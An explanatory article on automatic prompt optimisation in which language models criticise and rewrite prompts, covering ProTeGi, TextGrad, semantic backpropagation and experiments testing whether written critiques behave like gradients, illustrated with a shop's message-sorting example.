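# Self-feedback in prompt optimisation: language models that criticise and rewrite their own prompts

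## Prompts, gradients and feedback: the background

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Most people who use a model never change its weights, but they can change the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each input. Prompt optimisation is the search for a prompt that makes the model do a given task well. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to do much of this search. A model runs the prompt, writes down what went wrong, rewrites the prompt and repeats the cycle. The criticism is self-feedback, whether it is written by the model that does the task or by another language model in its place.

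### What a prompt does to fixed weights

A prompt leaves the weights alone and still changes the behaviour, which looks odd at first. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact account of how this can be. Current language models consist of stacked blocks. In each block an attention layer gathers information from the whole text, then passes the result to a second network, whose first act is to multiply it by a weight matrix $W$. Write $a$ for the attention layer's output without the prompt and $a+d$ for its output with the prompt. With the prompt, then, the block computes $W(a+d)$. The same result comes out without the prompt if one adds to $W$ the matrix

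$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}},$$

because $\Delta W\,a = Wd$. So the prompt has the effect of a small change to the weights.

This change is a mathematical equivalence, not a step that a computer carries out. Because $\Delta W$ depends on $a$, it differs from one word of the input to the next, so a prompt is not equivalent to a single retrained model. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extended the result to newer designs and tested it on Google's Gemma 3. With the weight changes and no prompt, the model generated the same text as the original did with the prompt. These results make it less surprising that a few sentences can stand in for retraining, but they don't show how to choose those sentences.

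### Why people optimise prompts

The most obvious reason is that many models are reachable only through an API, which takes in text and returns text. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) presents an optimiser designed for that situation, which needs training examples and an API but no access to the model's internals. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also points out that many applications cannot retrain the largest or best models.

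Wording also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews measurements in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning but different spacing, capitals or separators. For one older model, Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 45 points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a 30-point shift from changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt.

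Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring method made models look more sensitive to prompt wording than they are. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt wordings. On multiple-choice tests, conventional scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across wordings. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another language model checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

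That lowers many of the older figures, at least for average accuracy, but wording still matters. When people checked a sample of the answers by hand, 73% of the questions were answered either correctly under all 12 wordings or incorrectly under all 12. For the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the wording. Rigid scoring is also a risk for anyone who builds an optimiser, because a new prompt can raise the score just by teaching the model the expected answer format.

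The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats prompt optimisation as a search with two main parts, a space of candidate prompts and a way of estimating how well each one performs. When the search stops, it returns the prompt with the best estimated performance it has found. This estimate, the proxy score, can differ from the prompt's real quality on the task.

### A loss, a gradient and one step

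Ordinary training is also a search, over weights instead of words, but it can use a gradient, which prompt writers lack. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases.

Take a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, and one training example with input 2 and correct output 6. With squared error as the loss,

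$$L(w) = (2w-6)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = 4(2w-6).$$

The weight starts at $w=1$, where the model predicts 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. The minus sign means the loss falls as $w$ grows. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a chosen learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a rate of 0.1, the new weight is $1 - 0.1 \times (-16) = 2.6$. The model now predicts 5.2 and the loss is 0.64.

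With a learning rate of 0.3, the same gradient moves $w$ to 5.8, past the ideal value of 3, and the loss rises to 31.36. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, derives that on a bowl-shaped loss like this one, the rate must stay below 2 divided by the curvature, so below 0.25 here.

The text of a prompt cannot be differentiated because words don't vary continuously, and a text-only API returns no gradient. The proposed substitute is a textual gradient, a written critique of a prompt or its output that guides the next change to the prompt.

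### Negative feedback

Gradient descent with correct answers is a case of negative feedback, an older idea from control theory in which a measured error causes a correction that reduces the error. "Negative" means that the correction opposes the error, not that the feedback is critical. A thermostat, for example, measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns the heating on when the room is too cold.

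Two conditions have to hold. The measurement must depend on the real error. A thermostat whose sensor has stuck at 20 degrees leaves the heating off while the room freezes. And the correction must have the right sign: wire the switch backwards and the heating runs in a hot room. (Even with both in place, an oversized correction can overshoot, as it did with the learning rate of 0.3.)

In the numerical example, only the correct output, 6, ties the loss to the real error. If the model's own first prediction, 2, replaced it, the loss would become $(2w-2)^2$. At $w=1$ both this loss and its gradient are zero, so the weight would not change and the prediction would still be off by 4. A language model that reviews its own answers can do better than this, because reading an answer is a different computation from producing one and may reveal a mistake. Still, for any loop that claims to improve a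 prompt, it helps to identify what ties the feedback to the real error, as the 6 does here.

Ground truth is evidence of correctness that does not come from the models in the loop. Agrawal and colleagues list several forms, including reference answers, unit tests (short programs that check whether code works), compiler error messages and human graders' written explanations.

### Four roles in the loop

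Suppose a shop wants a language model to sort customer messages. Its first prompt is "Sort this message into billing, delivery, returns or other." A customer writes that they sent shoes back three weeks ago and still have no refund. The shop's staff would file this under returns.

The solver is the model that does the task. It takes the prompt and the message and answers "billing". The critic takes the prompt and the mistake and points out that the prompt gives no rule for refunds. The editor rewrites the prompt, adding the sentence "Requests for refunds go under returns." The selector chooses which prompt to keep. It might run the old and new prompts on 50 other messages that staff have already sorted, and keep whichever gets more right. Those 50 messages are a held-out set if the critic and the editor never use them.

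*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar loop with one more precaution. It divides 100, 200 or 300 examples into equal halves. The model that rewrites the prompt receives the errors from one half, and the rewritten prompts are kept or dropped based on their accuracy on the other half. After at most three rounds, the final score comes from a separate test set, because when a prompt is chosen for its high score, part of that score is usually due to luck with the examples used to choose it.

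One model can fill all of these roles without any change to its weights, because its role depends on the instructions it receives. A meta-prompt is a fixed instruction that tells a model to criticise, edit or compare prompts or their outputs. The shop's model sorts messages when given the sorting prompt. It becomes the critic when given the meta-prompt "Here are a prompt and some messages it got wrong; explain what in the prompt could have caused this", and the editor when told "Rewrite the prompt to remove this problem". When the shop shows it the answers that two prompts produced and asks which set is better, it is the selector. In that role it works as an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs.

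### Who criticises, and what the critic has to go on

Descriptions of models that "improve themselves" often conflate whether the critic is the same model as the solver with whether the loop uses ground truth. Any combination of answers to these two questions is possible, as the shop example can show.

| | Ground truth enters the loop | No ground truth enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic is the solver model** | The sorting model explains the mistakes that staff labels have exposed | The sorting model rereads its own unlabelled answers and criticises the doubtful ones |
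| **Critic is another model** | A larger model explains the mistakes that staff labels have exposed | A larger model reads the unlabelled answers and criticises those it would have sorted differently |

Pryzant and colleagues' method, ProTeGi, belongs in the top left cell. One model, gpt-3.5-turbo, solved the tasks, criticised the prompts and edited them, but dataset labels determined which answers counted as errors and which prompts survived. Stanford HAI's *TextGrad* (2024) allows written feedback from either the solver or a different model, and evaluation based on either a language model's opinion or the output of running code.

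A larger critic may well know things that the solver does not. This knowledge is useful, but it isn't ground truth, because it still comes from a model in the loop. A loop with an "LLM judge" may or may not use ground truth. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer alongside each response, so its scores drew on ground truth. Without that answer, the same judge would have had to rely on its own knowledge.

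A loop is label-free when no ground truth reaches the critic, the editor or the selector. If the shop hides the staff labels from the critic but uses them to count correct sortings when it chooses a prompt, the loop is not label-free.

### Revising an answer and revising a prompt

A model can also criticise and rewrite a single answer. Stanford HAI describes TextGrad doing both, repairing one piece of code in some cases and rewriting a reusable prompt in others. The two tasks share much of their method, but the feedback has to meet different requirements in each.

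If the critic's feedback leads the solver to move the shoe message from billing to returns, only that message is affected, but an edit to the prompt applies to every later message. A customer who writes "You charged me twice, please refund one payment" has a billing problem, yet the new sentence about refunds sends the message to returns. The critique was correct about the shoe message, but the edit made the sorter worse on other messages. Checking the shoe message alone would not reveal this, so the selector needs a spread of messages.

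Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning affects some examples differently from others. In Sadrieh's tests on four models, the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for an average of 54% of the per-example variability, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst on every example.

Prompt revision has the advantage that it can reuse evidence. The shop can pay staff to label a few hundred messages once, use the labels to improve the prompt, and then run that prompt on unlabelled messages. Answer revision needs new evidence for each answer, or has to proceed without any. For both reasons, proof that a model can correct its answers would not show that it can improve its prompts.

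### From paraphrases to critiques

Much of the earlier work on automatic prompt improvement required access to a model's internals, so people who had only an API could not use it. Two methods from 2022 treated the prompt as ordinary text, trying different versions and keeping those that scored well. Zhou and colleagues' Automatic Prompt Engineer had a language model generate variations on an instruction. GrIPS, by Prasad and colleagues, cut a prompt into phrases and deleted, swapped, paraphrased or added them.

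Pryzant and colleagues call this kind of search directionless. In the shop example, "Assign the message below to one of four categories" is a fair paraphrase of the first sorting prompt, but neither it nor any other paraphrase would add a rule about refunds, because a paraphrase keeps the original meaning and the first prompt had no such rule. The search uses the staff labels only to score candidates after they have been written.

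In 2023, ProTeGi added a critic before the editor. The critic received the examples that the prompt had got wrong, with their correct labels, and wrote reasons for the failures. The editor then changed the prompt to address those reasons. ProTeGi still used the labels to select prompts, but it also used them to help write the candidates.

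## How a model writes a critique and turns it into a new prompt

ProTeGi, the 2023 method that added a critic to the search, expands a prompt into dozens of candidates, cuts them back to a few, and repeats this several times.

### The three meta-prompts

The solver first runs the current prompt on a minibatch, a random sample of the labelled examples. A program compares the answers with the labels and collects the mistakes.

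Pryzant and colleagues give the critic four mistakes at a time. In the critic's meta-prompt, they explain that someone is trying to write a classifier prompt, quote the current version, and list the four examples it got wrong. They then ask for a fixed number of reasons why the prompt could have failed on those examples, each of which is one textual gradient.

The editor receives the same prompt and the same mistakes, plus one of the reasons. In its meta-prompt, that reason is worded as a fact ("the problem with this prompt is that...") and followed by a request for an improved version. The meta-prompt contains no instruction to question the critique and no limit on the size of the edit, though Pryzant and colleagues suggest that asking for larger or smaller edits could act as a learning rate.

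ProTeGi uses a last meta-prompt, borrowed from Automatic Prompt Engineer, to generate paraphrases of each edited prompt. It thus uses the undirected search of 2022 to try several wordings of the same idea.

### One step on the sorting prompt

Suppose the shop runs its original prompt, "Sort this message into billing, delivery, returns or other", on 64 messages that staff have already sorted, and the solver gets 16 wrong. One group of four might look like this.

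| Customer's message | Solver's answer | Staff label |
|---|---|---|
| I sent the shoes back three weeks ago and still have no refund. | billing | returns |
| The jacket is too small. Can your courier collect it? | delivery | returns |
| I posted the lamp back to you. Why did I get only half my money? | billing | returns |
| How long do I have to change my mind about a coat? | other | returns |

Asked for four reasons, the critic could write that the prompt

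- has no rule for messages about goods going back to the shop that also mention money or couriers;
- names the categories without defining them;
- does not mention questions about the returns policy;
- does not tell the model to consider how upset the customer is.

The last reason sounds plausible but is probably useless, and the editor will still act on it and produce a prompt about the customer's mood. The editor might turn the first reason into this prompt: "Sort this message into billing, delivery, returns or other. If the customer has sent goods back or wants to, choose returns, even if the message mentions money or a courier."

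This edit is better than "Requests for refunds go under returns", because the customer who wrote "You charged me twice, please refund one payment" has sent nothing back and stays under billing. It may still fail on other messages. A customer who has returned the wrong size and asks when the right one will arrive might belong under delivery. Reading the edit won't show how common such messages are, so the selector has to test the candidates on more of the sorted messages.

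### From 16 mistakes to 32 candidates

With the settings that Pryzant and colleagues used, 16 mistakes make four groups. The critic writes four reasons per group, which gives 16 critiques. The editor makes one edit per critique, and each edited prompt gets two paraphrases:

$$16\ \text{edits} + 32\ \text{paraphrases} = 48\ \text{candidates}.$$

Scoring all 48 candidate prompts would take a lot of compute, so ProTeGi draws eight at random. Any single edit has a one in six chance of being drawn, and there is a 43% chance that at least one of an edit and its two paraphrases is drawn. Most critiques are therefore dropped by chance, before the prompts they produced are tested on labelled examples. Critiques of similar mistakes often overlap, so less is lost.

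ProTeGi uses beam search, which keeps the best few candidates at every step, in this case four, and expands each of them at the next. A prompt that ranks third now can therefore still lead to the eventual winner. The first step has one parent prompt and sends eight candidates to selection, while later steps have four parents and send $4 \times 8 = 32$.

The selector could choose four prompts out of 32 by running every candidate on the same number of labelled examples, but this would use as many runs on weak prompts as on good ones. ProTeGi instead treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts tries to find the best ones in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate prompt is a machine, and a pull means running that prompt on a randomly chosen labelled example.

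One standard rule, the upper confidence bound or UCB, always tests the candidate with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the candidate's average score so far, $n$ is the number of examples it has run on, $t$ counts the rounds of testing and $c$ sets how much to favour candidates with few tests. Say that after 25 rounds of one example each, prompt A has sorted 18 of 20 messages correctly and prompt B has sorted 4 of 5. With $c=2$, the value that Pryzant and colleagues chose, A gets $0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70$ and B gets $0.80 + 1.60 = 2.40$. The next message goes to B, whose real accuracy is much less certain. When the budget runs out, the prompts with the best estimates stay in the beam.

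Most of the work in a step is testing candidate prompts. If each of four parent prompts produces 16 errors, the critic handles 16 requests and the editor handles 64. Selecting among the candidates takes 1,600 solver runs at 50 examples per candidate, the largest budget in the main comparison.

### What ProTeGi achieved in 2023

The experiments covered four yes-or-no classification tasks: detecting jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules), hate speech in English, lies in political statements, and sarcasm in Arabic. Pryzant and colleagues drew 50 development and 150 test examples for each task and averaged the results of three runs. The stated minibatch size of 64 exceeds the 50 development examples, so the batches must have come from a larger pool or repeated some examples. The model was a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the results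 are mainly of historical interest.

The measure was F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of real "yes" cases that the model finds. On average, ProTeGi beat the starting prompt by 15.3%, a search that cut up and rearranged phrases by 8.2%, and undirected paraphrasing by 3.9%.

The 15.3% gain overstates what the critiques contributed. Engineers had written the starting prompts in one quick pass, which left plenty of room for improvement. The figure also uses the best test score among the prompts in the final beam, so part of it is luck. The 3.9% margin over undirected search is a better guide, because that search generated the same number of candidates. Undirected search therefore achieved most of the gain without using information about its mistakes.

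When the critiques helped, they helped more on some tasks than on others. In a larger set of 12 runs per method, with a small scoring budget, ProTeGi reached 81% accuracy on jailbreak detection, against 76% for undirected search. On the other three tasks it led by one or two points. This may be because jailbreak detection was a new and poorly defined task in 2023, so the quickly written first prompt left out more information that the labelled examples could supply.

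Pryzant and colleagues also compared the beam with two simpler searches, keeping the total number of model calls the same.

| F1 score | Jailbreak | Lies | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large round of candidates, no repetition | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Greedy search, following one prompt at a time | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Beam of four prompts | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The bandit made at least as much difference. With 50 evaluations per candidate, UCB selection scored 0.85 on jailbreaks and 0.66 on lies, compared with 0.77 and 0.61 when the same number of evaluations was spread evenly. Performance peaked after about three of the six steps, which Pryzant and colleagues attributed to overfitting or to the search getting stuck.

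### Bad critiques, bad edits and the labels

Some of the published examples are odd. One message in the jailbreak data was a request for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project", which the solver failed to flag. The critic wrote that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks, and the editor then produced a prompt for detecting messages about child grooming, which is a different task. In the hate speech example, the critic wrote that the prompt assumed hate speech is always explicit. The editor's new prompt did not address this and gave a general definition of hate speech.

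An edit for the lie-detection task has a more basic fault, which Pryzant and colleagues don't mention. The starting prompt asked whether a statement was a lie, with "Yes" meaning a lie. The critic sensibly suggested considering the speaker's biases. The edited prompt mentions the biases but asks whether the statement is true, with "Yes" meaning true. A solver that followed the edited prompt would have its correct judgements marked wrong.

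ProTeGi can tolerate an edit that reverses the answers because it scores candidate prompts against labels, and such a prompt should score very badly. The labels also identify the mistakes, so the model only has to diagnose what caused them and rewrite the prompt to fix it.

### TextGrad: passing critiques back through several calls

ProTeGi improves a single prompt whose output a program can compare directly with a label. Many applications chain several model calls together, which makes it harder to tell which prompt caused an error. Suppose the shop handles long messages by having one call summarise the message in a sentence and another sort the summary. For the returned shoes, the summary reads "The customer wants a refund." The sorter's answer, "billing", is wrong but reasonable given that summary, so the summary prompt is the one that needs fixing.

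Neural networks have the same problem, since an error at the output may come from a weight many layers back. Backpropagation solves it with the chain rule, which multiplies rates of change along the path from the weight to the loss. In the earlier example, the prediction was $y = 2w$ and the loss was $(y-6)^2$. At $w=1$,

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{dL}{dy}\cdot\frac{dy}{dw} = (-8)\times 2 = -16,$$

the same gradient as before, now in two parts: how the loss depends on the prediction, and how the prediction depends on the weight.

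TextGrad, a software package by Mert Yuksekgonul and others at Stanford, copies this structure in words. It appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and in *Nature* in 2025. The package represents an application as a computation graph, in which every piece of text is a node and arrows run from the inputs of each call to its output. For a prompt $p$, an output $y$ and an evaluation $L$, Yuksekgonul and colleagues write the backward pass as

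$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}(y, L), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\!\left(p,\, y,\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right).$$

Here $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ stands for a request to a language model for written criticism. The next request includes the critique of the output and asks how to improve the prompt in light of it, with no multiplication involved. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradients a metaphor, and experiments are needed to test how well it holds.

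In the shop's two-call system, one round goes like this.

1. In the forward pass, the shop's program runs both calls and records the summary and the answer "billing".
2. An evaluator compares the answer with the staff label and writes the loss: "Wrong. This message belongs under returns."
3. The critic works backwards. It criticises the answer, then the summary ("It leaves out that the customer has already sent the shoes back"), then the prompt behind the summary ("It should ask what has happened to the goods").
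4. The editor rewrites that prompt: "Summarise this message in one sentence, including what the customer wants and whether they have sent anything back."

When several later calls use the same text, TextGrad gathers the critiques from all of them. It does the same for a batch of examples, joining the critiques end to end, whereas ordinary training adds up numerical gradients. The backward pass needs at most one extra request for each arrow in the graph.

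### Written losses and where they come from

The loss can be almost anything that ends up as text. TextGrad's documentation, which credits ProTeGi with the term "textual gradients", gives an example that uses no ground truth. GPT-4o was asked how long 30 shirts take to dry in the sun if 25 take an hour, and it answered 1.2 hours. The loss was an instruction to evaluate the answer critically, and the same model responded that drying time isn't proportional to the number of shirts. After the update, the answer was one hour.

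Another example in the documentation does use a label. GPT-3.5 counted seven vegetables in a list of ten, and its answer scored 0 for accuracy when compared with the correct one. GPT-4o's critique recommended spelling out the addition. The new prompt told GPT-3.5 to count each item individually and check the total, and it then answered ten.

TextGrad's general instructions differ usefully from ProTeGi's by telling the critic not to write a new version itself and to give no feedback on text that already works well. They also tell the editor that the feedback may be noisy and to identify which parts of it are correct. Two years later, *STEVE* (2026), a paper on stabilising this kind of optimisation, lists an editing request with nearly the same wording as TextGrad's.

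The instructions don't always work. In an example from the appendix to Yuksekgonul and colleagues' paper, the solver correctly counted eight animals, but the feedback on its answer recommended a shorter reply so that the function checking the answer would run faster. That feedback was then included in the request to criticise the prompt.

### TextGrad's results

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-4o criticise and rewrite prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5, in 12 rounds with three examples each. They kept each new prompt only if it did better than the old one on a validation set, a separate batch of labelled examples. They compared the results with those from the starting prompt, which told the model to think step by step, and from DSPy, a system that searches for good worked examples to put in the prompt.

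| Accuracy (%) | Starting prompt | DSPy | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 72.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

On two of the three tasks, the written critiques did exactly as well as DSPy's choice of examples, with a shorter prompt that is cheaper to run. The improved maths prompt contains only general advice, such as restating the problem and checking each calculation. It has nothing like the shop's rule about returned goods, which depends on how one business sorts its messages.

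The validation check used far more labelled evidence than the critic, which saw three examples per round for 12 rounds, or 36 in all. For the counting and word-sorting tasks, the validation set had 100 examples, so 12 rounds meant 1,200 comparisons with correct answers. For maths, it had 300 examples, which meant 3,600 comparisons. *TextReg* (2026) still used the schedule of three examples per round for 12 rounds, both for TextGrad and for its own method.

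Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used TextGrad to revise individual answers. On 39 hard programming problems from the site LeetCode, GPT-4o solved 23% on its first attempt, 31% with Reflexion (an earlier method in which a model reflects on failed tests) and 36% with TextGrad, a lead of about two problems over Reflexion. The critic had access to the results of some simple tests, but harder, hidden tests determined the score.

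For GPQA Diamond, 198 questions from a graduate-level science benchmark, the critic had no tests or answers to check against. Accuracy rose from 51% to 55%, a gain of about eight questions. TextGrad revised each solution three times and took a majority vote over all the versions, whereas the baseline gave one answer, so some of the gain may come from the voting.

In other applications, the outside evidence came from simulators. For drug design, a program estimated how strongly each proposed molecule would bind to a protein, and GPT-4o used that estimate to write its criticism. Binding estimates improved for all 58 proteins tested, though nobody had made the molecules in a laboratory.

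### The correction from semantic backpropagation

When the chain rule is applied to a prediction $y = wx$, the rate at which $y$ changes with the weight $w$ is $x$, so one has to know $x$ to know what changing the weight will do. TextGrad's equation for the prompt omits the corresponding input, which is the question. The critic receives only the prompt, the output and the feedback on the output.

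Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems*, consider this a critical flaw. They argue that a critic that cannot read the question may push the prompt towards memorising the last right answer. In the shop example, the critic would be given the wrong answer, "billing", and the right one, "returns", but not the customer's message, so it might well suggest that the prompt favour returns.

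The objection applies more to the equations than to the software, because the sample request in the appendix to Yuksekgonul and colleagues' paper includes the user's question along with the prompt and the answer. The objection is more serious for calls that combine several texts from earlier calls, because the right criticism of one text depends on what the others contributed.

Wang and colleagues call the corrected version semantic backpropagation. In this version, the feedback for each input takes account of all the other inputs to the same call. To revise a prompt, the method gives the editor a record of the other inputs, the output and the feedback on that output, and the editor works out what to change.

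To test this, Wang and colleagues built a small system with three prompts and gave it no information about the tasks. It scored 93.2% on GSM8K, against 78.2% for TextGrad. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, it scored 82.5% against 48.7% on the language tasks and 85.6% against 66.9% on the algorithmic tasks. The two methods nearly tied on programming problems, at 27.8% and 27.6%. Most of these gaps are large, but they are differences between two complete systems, and Wang and colleagues had to modify TextGrad to run without task-specific assumptions.

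Their other experiment is more informative because it removes one part at a time from the same system. The task was again to spot political lies. Five prompts each analysed one attribute of a statement, such as the speaker's party or job, and a sixth combined the analyses.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Feedback ignores the other inputs | 63.2 | 4.1 |
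| No feedback for the editor | 66.0 | 2.8 |
| Every edit accepted, with no check against labels | 49.2 | 5.0 |

Ignoring the other inputs lowered the score by eight points, and removing the feedback altogether lowered it by five. The first result supports the correction, but the standard errors are so large that either difference could be due to chance. Accepting every edit lowered the score by 22 points, which is much too large a drop to be chance. Without the check, the system did no better than a coin toss, even though the editor still received feedback on labelled mistakes. Wang and colleagues concluded that the check is essential, since no theory guarantees that such a step improves anything.

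### Longer chains

Semantic backpropagation gives the critic more context, but the critic still has to identify which call was at fault. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, describe how TextGrad can blame the wrong call when one call retrieves information and another uses it to answer. If the retrieved text is wrong, the critic may blame the answering prompt, and the editor then rewrites that prompt in a way that leads the answerer to invent the missing facts. A mistake by the answerer can also lead to changes in a retrieval prompt that was working. In the shop, blaming the sorter for the poor summary could bring back the rule that all refunds are returns, along with the error on double charges.

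Longer chains of calls make matters worse. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), including TextGrad co-creator James Zou, report in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* that 10 to 20 calls can be enough to cause trouble. If every critique includes all the later ones, the messages grow until the useful correction is lost in them. If the critic summarises instead, a precise fix to one line of code can turn into advice to make the algorithm more efficient.

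Chen and colleagues' alternative drops the long backward chain. Each call gets its own critic, by default the same model that made the call, which reviews the output against a written list of criteria. The critics have no correct intermediate results to compare with, because the labels cover only the system's final answers. The method instead uses the labels to select edits, discarding any that lower performance on the validation set.

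## Does a written critique behave like a gradient?

Passing a critique back through many calls only makes sense if the critique works like a gradient. Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduce gradients as a metaphor, but later call automatic differentiation "a strong analogy" for TextGrad. They also borrow techniques from it, such as momentum, which lets the editor also read earlier versions of the prompt. If critiques work like gradients, wrong labels should ruin a prompt, and a longer run should fit the training examples more and more closely.

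In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) restated the metaphor as a testable "gradient hypothesis", the hypothesis that feedback from a language model behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. They began with a project that assumed this, and tried numerous versions of the project before questioning the hypothesis.

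### Five premises in one analogy

The hypothesis combines several premises, and some could be true without the others. The one-weight model from the background section, which predicts $2w$ when the input is 2, illustrates each premise with numbers. For a label $y$, the model's gradient is $4(2w-y)$.

| Premise | In the numerical example | What it predicts for critiques |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient gives a direction | At $w=1$ the gradient is −16, so a larger $w$ lowers the loss | Edits should raise accuracy on the training examples |
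| It depends on the loss | Changing the label from 6 to −2 changes the gradient from −16 to 16 | Wrong labels should lead to worse prompts |
| It has a usable size | The gradient is −16 at $w=1$, −3.2 at $w=2.6$ and 0 at $w=3$ | Critiques of correct answers should change little |
| It can pass through steps | Multiplying −8 by 2 gives −16 | Criticising the output and then the prompt should beat rewriting the prompt directly |
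| It can be added to others | Labels of 6 and −2 for the same input give −16 + 16 = 0 | Conflicting critiques should cancel out |

Dependence on the loss is the easiest of these to test, because a researcher only has to change the labels and rerun the loop. In the example, one step with the wrong label takes $w$ from 1 to −0.6. The model then predicts −1.2, further from the real answer of 6 than its first prediction.

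### Training on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role and tested it on three tasks. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions also used in the TextGrad experiments. Web of Lies is a set of logic puzzles in which people accuse each other of lying, and the solver has to say whether each of three people tells the truth. The right answer is occasionally "unknown" because the puzzle doesn't give enough information. In Multistep Arithmetic, the solver has to calculate with unfamiliar operators defined in the problem.

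Each run used 30 training questions in ten batches of three, so the loop rewrote the prompt ten times. In trials without validation, every new prompt replaced the old one, just as new weights replace old ones in gradient descent. In trials with validation, the editor wrote three candidates per batch, and the best replaced the current prompt only if it did better on 50 other labelled questions. Melcer and colleagues ran 30 trials of each version without validation but only five of each with it, because validation used so many tokens. Even so, the experiments cost about $42,500 at list prices.

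In the main comparison, the critic received wrong answers presented as correct. For GPQA, the answer given was the option after the right one. For Web of Lies it was a random answer, and for Multistep Arithmetic it was the true answer plus a random whole number from −10 to 10. A few of the random replacements were probably right by chance, but nearly all the labels were wrong.

The wrong labels caused no detectable harm. Melcer and colleagues made four comparisons on each of three tasks, testing two ways of writing the critique, each with and without validation. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant loss of accuracy on the test questions. The p-values (the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the labels had no effect) ranged from 0.20 to 0.94, well above the threshold of 0.0125, which was stricter than the usual 0.05 to allow for the number of comparisons. The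 result was the same when a language model judged the solver's answers and the labels were used only to improve that judge's prompt.

Wrong labels do much more harm to training with real gradients than to prompt optimisation with written critiques. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports results for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, with 60% of the labels replaced by random ones. Test accuracy was about 48% after ordinary training and about 95% after retraining without the examples that the paper's method flagged as mislabelled. Removing the same number of examples at random left accuracy at about 50%.

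The strength of the null result as evidence depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), the power was 0.79 in each comparison without validation and 0.12 in each with it. With five trials, the validated comparisons would miss even a large effect almost nine times out of ten, so they are almost uninformative about wrong labels. The trials without validation are good evidence against the kind of collapse that a gradient would produce when nearly every label is wrong, but they don't rule out a smaller loss.

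The one hint of harm came from Multistep Arithmetic, where prompts did worse when both the training and validation questions had wrong labels than when only the training questions did (p = 0.024). Melcer and colleagues treat this test as exploratory, and it compares five trials with five. The result is consistent with the 22-point loss Wang and colleagues saw when they accepted every edit without checking it. Labels may matter more for selecting prompts than for criticising them.

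### No answers, and no questions either

Accuracy on Web of Lies without validation fell significantly when the critic received only the puzzles and the solver's outputs, with no answers (p ≤ 0.002 for both ways of writing the critique). Melcer and colleagues found no significant drop on the other two tasks.

A missing answer does damage and a false one does not, probably in part because a false answer still shows what an answer looks like. In Web of Lies, the solver said "unknown" far too often, and a label such as "yes, no, yes" shows that it should commit to yes or no more often, even if the yeses and noes are in the wrong places.

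Melcer and colleagues also had the model rewrite prompts without seeing any questions, outputs or labels from the training data. Asking it to rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning brought no significant improvement. But when they asked it to rewrite the prompt for better quality and accuracy, the new prompts beat the starting prompt on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Starting prompts such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" left plenty of room for improvement, and the model could add some helpful general advice without the data.

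Without validation, the full loop with correct labels still beat this blind rewriting on Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, with p-values of about 0.00001. The appendix also lists a p-value of 0.0045 for GPQA, which would pass the threshold, although the main text does not count it as a difference. These results give the direction premise some support, since reading the solver's attempts usually led to better prompts.

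### Chains, sums and step sizes

Melcer and colleagues tested the chain rule by comparing two ways of turning the same feedback into a new prompt. In the gradient-like version, the model criticises the outputs in one request, uses that criticism to criticise the prompt in a second, and rewrites the prompt in a third. In the one-step version, it goes from the evaluated outputs to a new prompt in a single request.

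Without validation, the chained version did better than the one-step version on Web of Lies (p = 0.0037). The one-step version may have been better on Multistep Arithmetic, but the p-value of 0.030 was above the threshold of 0.025. There was no significant difference on GPQA. Spelling out intermediate criticism appears to help in some cases, as working through a problem in stages often does, but these results can be explained without assuming that the stages act like factors in a product.

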